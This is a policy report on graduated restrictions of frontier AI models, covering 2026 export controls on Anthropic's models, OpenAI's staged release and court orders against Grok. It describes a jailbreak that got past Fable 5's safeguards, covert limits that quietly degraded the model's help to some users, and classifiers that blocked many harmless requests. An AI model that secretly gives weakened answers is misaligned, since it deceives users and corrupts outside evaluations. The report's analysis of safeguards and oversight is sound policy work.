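Several groups want Congress to go further. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, about a week after OpenAI released its own blueprint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the bill's terms. ARI, an advocacy group, has a rival plan.

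| Proposal | Place of partial restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | After fines and a freeze on new models | A listed violation and an extreme case |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | No separate step reported; the government could block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None at the pre-release evaluation, which cannot block deployment | Not applicable |
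| ARI's blueprint | In emergency orders, alongside a halt or recall | Present or imminent severe harm |

None of these plans would use a partial restriction as an ordinary penalty for misconduct. Anthropic's framework comes closest. It would let an agency act if a developer failed to publish required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. The agency could limit the use of models already on the market only in extreme cases.

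This order protects existing users, who may have built their work around a model, and the freeze on new models has a clear condition for ending. The freeze could cost a developer more than a narrow limit on one current model would, especially if competitors were about to release something better. It also does nothing about a danger in a model that people are already using. The framework allows limits on current models only "as needed to reduce catastrophic risks", so these limits would be a precaution even when a breach had triggered them, and a missing report about a harmless model should not lead to a limit.

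Anthropic offers lawmakers several safeguards against overreach, to combine as they choose:

- The agency might have to sue for any remedy, with temporary measures or a faster procedure when a catastrophe is imminent.
- It might be able to act only on the listed violations, and never on its own assessment of a model's risk.
- It might have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, with quick judicial review for developers that object.

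The limit on the agency's own judgement could be dangerous, because government experts who found a serious risk that an outside evaluator had missed could not act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and warns that developers may look for the most lenient evaluator. A rule of equal treatment has fewer drawbacks and would make it harder for officials to single out a company they disliked.

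The bill that Anthropic circulated appears to set a much higher bar for restricting a model than its framework does. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. A developer's failure to hire a competent evaluator would not meet that test alone. The bill would also override some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

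OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation before release mandatory, but Khan points out that the government evaluator could not stop the release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to give developers a reason to be careful, and Khan notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle without working out the details. Liability may deter a company that expects to survive the lawsuit, but it comes too late to limit access to a model that an evaluator has just found dangerous.

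ARI would give the government more power in an emergency, when senior officials could order a developer to halt its work, recall a model or adopt specific mitigations, which could include limits on users or capabilities. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. Unlike the EU's restriction power, these orders would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

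Outside emergencies, ARI relies on penalties for developers that fall short of federal standards, but does not specify them. It proposes that when a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they settle the dispute. A narrower rule could let the developer continue with verified users in the meantime, so the public would lose less if the developer turned out to be right.

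Two of the bills in Congress also leave room for intermediate steps, the AI Kill Switch Act through throttling and the MONITOR Act through approval before release. A regulator that can refuse approval could in principle grant it for only some users or uses, but lawmakers would do better to write this power into the law, since a developer could otherwise argue that the regulator may only approve or refuse a model outright.

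## What happened when governments restricted frontier models in 2026?

Governments restricted AI products from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2026. Officials and judges relied on export controls, an informal request, national internet blocks and a civil injunction, rather than on laws written for frontier models. A court in Amsterdam came closest to imposing a graduated sanction, in a case about xAI's chatbot, Grok.

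### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to the company said that officials had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

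Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this and contacted Anthropic on 12 June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, an official said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said instead that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a fault.

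At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to give either model to any foreign person, wherever located, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

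The order was formally a partial restriction, because Americans could keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order was in effect a ban on two products, and Anthropic continued to sell its other models.

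### An untested legal power

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Neither requires the company to have done anything wrong. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The second, in the department's regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

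The department often sends private letters like this, called "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually bar semiconductor companies from supplying particular customers without a licence. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that the department does not already have that power.

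Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Whether the order exceeded the government's authority remains unresolved, and the department can try the same method again.

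### The dispute over severity

Officials gave several explanations for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence could use the models, without giving details. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

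Anthropic denied the last of these claims, saying that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when given the same material, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the order did little for security, because a foreign intelligence service could have switched to Kimi the same day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

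A White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. The agency may well have confirmed that the bypass worked, but this would not show how much it would help an attacker. The public evidence favours Anthropic on that point, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government has published no evaluation supporting the more alarming account.

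### How the restriction ended

Talks went on almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks had "yielded significant progress", and reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic said the listed organisations were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure.

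This was the first restriction in the case to be partial in practice as well as on paper. Anthropic could apply it because checking whether a customer is on a list is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of people. It also had the odd result that the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for a few trusted users, while the safer public version stayed unavailable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

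- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government about supplying other partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

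Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but did not say how common they were, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies them. In effect, the government replaced a restriction on who could use Fable 5 with a restriction on what Fable 5 would do, which slightly inconveniences everyone who writes software with it.

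### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI accepted a milder limit on the day that Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that the company would start with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20. OpenAI reported that Sol had found bugs in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own, which kept it below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. The company objected to making such previews routine, arguing that they keep the best tools from the people who defend computer networks.

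CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

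It is hard to believe that this was only a staged release, as the official's account implies, because OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its two best models two weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke openly of an approval process that involved Lutnick, according to Quartz (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

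The limit on Sol probably did much less harm than the one on Fable 5, because nobody had yet built a business around Sol and older OpenAI models remained available.

### Grok's image tools

The Grok cases began with users of the social network X asking Grok to undress people in photographs, soon after xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

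On the weekend of 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Fortune, 2026). An Indonesian minister said the block would protect women, children and the public from fake pornography. Both governments blocked the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses, because of one function. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X gave "a written commitment containing concrete steps" (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). Indonesian officials said they would keep checking for violations and could suspend Grok again if they found any.

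In Britain the regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but continued its investigation. X also announced that it would block such images in countries where they are illegal, and it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Ofcom had not ordered any of these changes. Possible fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and the blocks in Asia may both have contributed, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered.

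Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court in Amsterdam. Shortly before the hearing, the charity used Grok to produce a video of an undressed person, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The judge accepted that X had taken some voluntary measures but found reasonable doubt about whether they worked.

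On 26 March the court ordered that Grok must not generate images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or produce or distribute child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while the chatbot can still produce these images. The companies also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

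Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. A company would reach that maximum after 100 days and then owe nothing more for further disobedience unless Offlimits returned to court. These sums are small for businesses of this size. Losing Grok's place on X would probably hurt more, but that part of the order would be enforced by the same capped penalty.

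The Dutch order had a problem similar to the one with Fable 5. Its scope depends on where the person in the picture lives, which Grok does not check and a user may not know. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, reads the judgment as meaning that Grok can therefore no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. Anthropic's shutdown followed the same logic, but the worldwide ban on Fable 5 stopped a great deal of useful work, whereas a worldwide ban on undressing strangers barely affects legitimate users.

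The larger regulators have been slower. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content but still had no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had discovered an unrelated fault in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed at once. The European Commission opened an investigation in January under its rules for large online platforms and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week as her article. She doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much if the authorities do not enforce the existing ones.

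### Did any of these work as a graduated sanction?

| Case | Breach alleged | Partial in practice | Reasons and exit condition published | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not as a legal ground; officials complained of "recklessness" | Only for Mythos 5, from 26 June | No; journalists obtained the letters | Shutdown, listed organisations, general release of Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Yes, by user | No exit condition | Preview, then general release |
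| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Public protection was the main stated aim | No, the whole chatbot | Reasons yes; return depended on X's promises | Block, then conditional return |
| Grok in the Netherlands | Yes | Yes, by function | Yes, in a written judgment | Prohibition, daily penalty, removal from X during a breach |

The Dutch case meets more of the tests than the other cases. Offlimits had to present evidence, the companies could answer it, and anyone can read what Grok must stop doing. Yet the judge had an easier task than a regulator of frontier models usually would, because everyone can recognise an image that undresses a real person, and such images have almost no legitimate use. A request to find a software flaw, by contrast, may come from a criminal or from the software's owner.

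The action against Anthropic roughly resembles the pyramid of responsive regulation. Officials asked for cooperation, punished what they saw as a refusal, relaxed the punishment as the company cooperated, and kept the threat of reimposing it. OpenAI agreed to a similar request and received gentler treatment. But officials went from a telephone call to the shutdown of two products within a day, without the intermediate steps that the theory recommends. Anthropic also breached no duty, because the executive order made cooperation voluntary.

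It was also unclear whether the order was a precaution or a sanction. The official who wanted the models locked down until government systems were secure described a precaution. Other officials told Fox Business that the company could have avoided the controls by taking their concerns more seriously, which makes the order sound like a penalty for the company's attitude. By September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other developers could not tell whether to improve their safeguards or their relations with the administration.

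### Arbitrariness and the case for speed

Critics from different political camps objected to the lack of clear rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato also dislikes formal licensing, but argued that these restrictions were worse because an established licensing agency has to give technical reasons and allow appeals. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the use of private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Kessler confirmed to the same committee that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter, and said that the law did not require them to.

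Just Security noted that some observers saw the June order as an attack on Anthropic in particular because of its earlier dispute with the government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The later request to OpenAI weakens this theory, since it shows that officials also worried about hacking abilities in other companies' models. It does not refute the theory, because officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request, as they did with OpenAI.

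Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Many were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The restriction was meant to improve security, but for two weeks or more it took the model away from some of the people doing defensive work. The article expected the episode to raise doubts abroad about relying on American AI.

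The argument for speed is still serious. If officials believed that the public could use Fable 5 to access the full hacking abilities of Mythos, every day of delay gave attackers more time. An ordinary rule takes months to write, and Ofcom's investigation shows how long a careful case can last. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. The government also had a good reason not to publish the bypass itself, since others might have copied it.

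These points justify acting on 12 June better than they justify what followed. Officials could have kept the technique secret and still published the level of risk that concerned them and the test Fable 5 would have to pass. They had 18 days to do so. Spencer Fane, which had an interest in the matter because it had acted for Legion, points out that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he still set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in statute.

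Under the emergency orders that ARI proposes, Lutnick could still have stopped both models on the Friday evening, as he did. But he would have had to go to court by the Monday evening to keep them offline, and Anthropic could have used its tests of rival models as evidence against him.

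## Can a developer narrow a model's use when ordered to?

A developer can usually narrow the use of a hosted model, provided it built the right controls before the order arrived. Anthropic had no way to restrict use by nationality in June 2026, so an order that covered only some users led to a shutdown. Developers already run many of the other controls a regulator would need, because they use them to prevent misuse and ration computing power.

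### The deployment corrections of 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways a developer can limit a model after release. The developer can restrict who uses the model, how much they use it, what they use it for and what it can do, or shut it down entirely. The paper is about companies responding to dangers they have discovered, but a company obeying a regulator would have the same tools. A developer can also combine these limits, for instance by letting only outside auditors retrain the model.

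In one fictional scenario, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour, which leads them to build more capable agents. Someone uses the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except customers it had listed in advance as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other protections.

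The company in this story can act quickly because it prepared. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to include the right to restrict access in their customer agreements, and to arrange fallbacks for those who would lose service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous monitoring and set thresholds for acting. A regulator could require all of this from every frontier developer before anyone breaks a rule, because without it even a partial restriction may turn into a shutdown.

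### Limits on who, how much and where

Verified access has developed furthest in cybersecurity. Approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak program, which has two levels, get fewer refusals when they do security work. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers more advanced security testing and is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship model, only for Red customers, and it requires a further approval for a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber. Even then, an administrator has to switch on the extra access for particular staff or projects.

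Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes an account harder to steal. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. OpenAI therefore already runs a small graduated restriction, in which a user who fails a condition loses only the riskier abilities.

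With such levels in place, a developer ordered to reserve a capability for verified professionals could probably do so within a day by moving it up a level. Admitting more professionals takes much longer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced programs for security staff and life scientists, but at the time only a set of American organisations could use the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1. Until a developer has vetted enough people, limiting a model to verified users shuts out many people doing legitimate work.

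Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't establish what the customer will do. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI cannot easily confirm that permission from a request, so it relies partly on the customer's honesty.

Usage caps are simpler. The developer counts each account's requests, or the actions its agents take, and refuses any above a limit. Companies already do this. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let many subscribers spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. A developer that already counts usage should be able to lower the limit almost at once. Caps are suited to harms that require many requests or actions, such as mass disinformation. They don't prevent a single dangerous answer, and a cap on each account does little if the developer doesn't know who holds the accounts.

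A regional limit can be equally fast, since the developer can refuse customers whose billing details or internet connections place them in a given country. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that OpenAI has begun restricting access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. But billing details and internet connections only roughly indicate where someone is and don't show citizenship, so a regional limit would not have satisfied the June order against Anthropic. A regulator that wants a restriction to start immediately should define it by facts the developer already records.

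### Classifiers and the safety margin

All of these limits apply to a customer or an account. A safety classifier instead checks each request and answer during the conversation, so the same person can get help with a spreadsheet but not with a cyberattack.

A developer has to choose how dangerous a request must look before its classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold well inside the range of harmless requests, and calls the extra blocked range a safety margin. If the classifier makes a small mistake, or someone tricks it slightly, any request that wrongly gets through is likely to come from the margin and do no harm. Anthropic knowingly blocks harmless requests as a result, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

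Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones. Harmful requests are so rare that about 99 out of every 100 blocked requests would be harmless, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. The table compares this classifier with a narrower and a wider one.

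| Safety margin | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 990 | 99,990 |
| Wide | 99.9% | 5% | 999 | 499,950 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the medium one blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it stops. Moving from medium to wide blocks more than 44,000 for each one. That would be a poor trade if the harmful requests were for spam, but could be a good one if a single answer might help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator therefore shouldn't set the same catch rate for every danger. It should also limit false alarms, since a developer could catch 100% of harmful requests by blocking everything.

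According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June. It accepted a very high rate of false alarms because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained and tested the classifier. In the company's tests, the August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. After the update, people could ask about lab results or symptoms, but Fable 5 still would not help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

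A regulator could use the same sequence, ordering a broad block immediately and setting a deadline for the developer to make it more precise. Without a deadline, a company under a sanction might prefer to leave the broad block in place and let its customers blame the regulator.

A regulator that tracked only the number of blocked requests could mistake a looser restriction for a more accurate one. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's. Part of that drop came from a policy change that let the public use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

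Classifiers also miss some of the requests they are meant to block. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of dangerous tasks. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An order that demanded perfect blocking would in practice require the developer to withdraw the model.

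### Routing to a weaker model

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes false alarms less costly, because a biology student gets a somewhat worse answer, not a refusal. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such switch. (A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 1% in the example.)

Developers can quickly start routing requests to an older model if that model is still running. A regulator could order a developer to route all its customers this way, which would require no classifier and leave nobody without service. But routing withholds only the capabilities that the older model lacks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, which received Fable 5's blocked cybersecurity requests, could identify the same vulnerabilities that had led to the June order. A regulator that wants a request to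 go unanswered has to order a refusal. Anthropic can also set Fable 5 to refuse requests, and did so in some of its own tests.

### Removing a capability by training

A developer can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model, so that users couldn't reach it even if a classifier failed. O'Brien and colleagues mention several methods, including further training on selected examples, training on human feedback, and concept erasure, which edits a concept out of the model's internal workings. They say little about how well these methods work. Any of them would take longer than changing a cap, because the developer has to retrain the model and test whether the ability is gone and other abilities have suffered.

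Removing the ability from a model would also take it away from people who use it well. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A model that knew nothing about such toxins would be less useful to drug researchers. Anthropic instead kept the split between Fable for the public and Mythos for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

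Removing an ability from a model makes sense when the ability has almost no legitimate use, like Grok's ability to undress strangers in photos. It works poorly as a temporary sanction, because the developer would have to restore the ability after meeting the exit condition, or keep an unmodified copy of the model in the meantime. If the developer kept a copy, the regulator would also have to check who could use it.

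### Why users must know about a restriction

In June 2026 Anthropic tried limiting Fable 5 without telling the people affected. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. According to the card, Fable 5 would give less effective help to anyone developing frontier language models. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal signals or lightly retraining it, and none of this would "be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

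AI researchers reacted within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was also angry. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though he found them frustrating, and described the hidden limit as the damaging part.

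Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said that users would now see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and that software connected to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation for first choosing a hidden safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false alarms.

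The explanation has some merit, since attackers can learn where the boundary is from a message that appears at every block. But hidden limits harm people who have done nothing wrong. In a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests, and none of the users who sent them could tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best effort. An engineer might build on a bad answer or spend days looking for an error. Outside scientists who tested the model could publish results that understate its abilities.

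Secrecy would weaken a regulator's sanction in other ways too. Users who don't know they were blocked can't report a mistaken block, so the regulator loses one of its best sources of information about false alarms. Other developers also can't learn from a sanction they don't know about. The regulator can require the developer to tell users plainly that a restriction applied and give them a way to contest it, while letting the developer keep the exact trigger secret from everyone but the regulator.

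### Resellers and internal use

A developer may not control every channel that distributes its model. Customers could get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore the cloud versions as quickly as possible. Restrictions can also be uneven if a reseller applies them later or differently than the developer does. OpenAI uses separate names for its restricted models on Amazon's service and forbids Daybreak customers to resell or pass on their access. An order should name each channel and require the developer to put the same limits into its contracts with resellers.

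Customer controls don't restrict the developer's own staff unless the developer chooses to apply them internally. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that under the hidden limits Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for others who tried to do the same. A regulator worried about internal experiments could require staff and agents to go through the same identity checks, caps and logs as customers. That is technically possible, but it would slow the company's research and give it a strong motive to find exceptions.

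### Open weights and substitution

The toolkit of O'Brien and colleagues does not cover open-weight models, some of which refuse very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received.

Users of a restricted hosted model can move to an open one, and they lose more the further it lags behind the restricted model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

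The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider in hacking ability, which matters more for many restrictions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier generation of open models trailed by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

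These gaps roughly limit how long a restriction can keep an ability away from the public. If open models trail by four to seven months and a regulator restricts a hacking ability three months after a closed model first offers it, anyone could download a model with a similar ability one to four months later. After that, a year-long order would still cost the developer money but would do little more for safety.

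Limiting access to the strongest closed models is still useful, because defenders can use a few months to find and repair flaws, and each new frontier model opens a new gap with open-weight models. Uren (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such limits have become pointless. But the time may be worth less than it appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

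Customers can also switch immediately to another company's closed model. If the restriction is a precaution, the regulator should apply it to every model with the same dangerous ability. A sanction is harder to design because only the offending company deserves it, and that company's customers can still switch.

### Checking that the developer complies

To check compliance, a regulator could begin with the developer's logs. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. That may be enough to investigate a recent attack, but not to check compliance with an order that lasts six months. The company is also moving business customers to a system that, by its description, keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and leaves any human review to the customer by default. An inspector who wanted to read those records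 might have to ask thousands of customers.

The regulator could do most checks without reading conversations. The developer could keep a separate log of when each request arrived, whether the account was verified, whether a classifier blocked the request and which model answered. If the order reserves an ability for verified users, the log should contain no requests from unverified accounts that the less restricted model answered. Such a log would reveal much less about customers than their conversations would, so the developer could keep it until the order ends.

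A dishonest developer could leave entries out of the log. Auditors could compare it with billing records and resellers' figures. They would also need to inspect the software settings and the list of employees who can use an unrestricted version, because internal use may produce no bills.

Test accounts provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The regulator could open ordinary accounts with the developer and with each reseller, then send requests that the model should refuse. If it sent 300 such requests, chosen at random from a large collection, and the model refused them all, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate for that collection was below 1%. (At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The result doesn't cover kinds of requests missing from the collection, so the regulator would have to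 keep adding new ones. It should also send harmless requests to measure how often the model wrongly refuses them. The developer must not be able to recognise the accounts, or it could apply the restriction only to them.

The nearest precedent for a compliance check is CAISI's testing of Fable 5's safeguards for the US government. Anthropic has since promised to give government partners early access to the safeguards on its most advanced models, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Those tests measure how strong a safeguard is, but a compliance check also has to establish that it is running for every customer the order covers, including months after testing ends.

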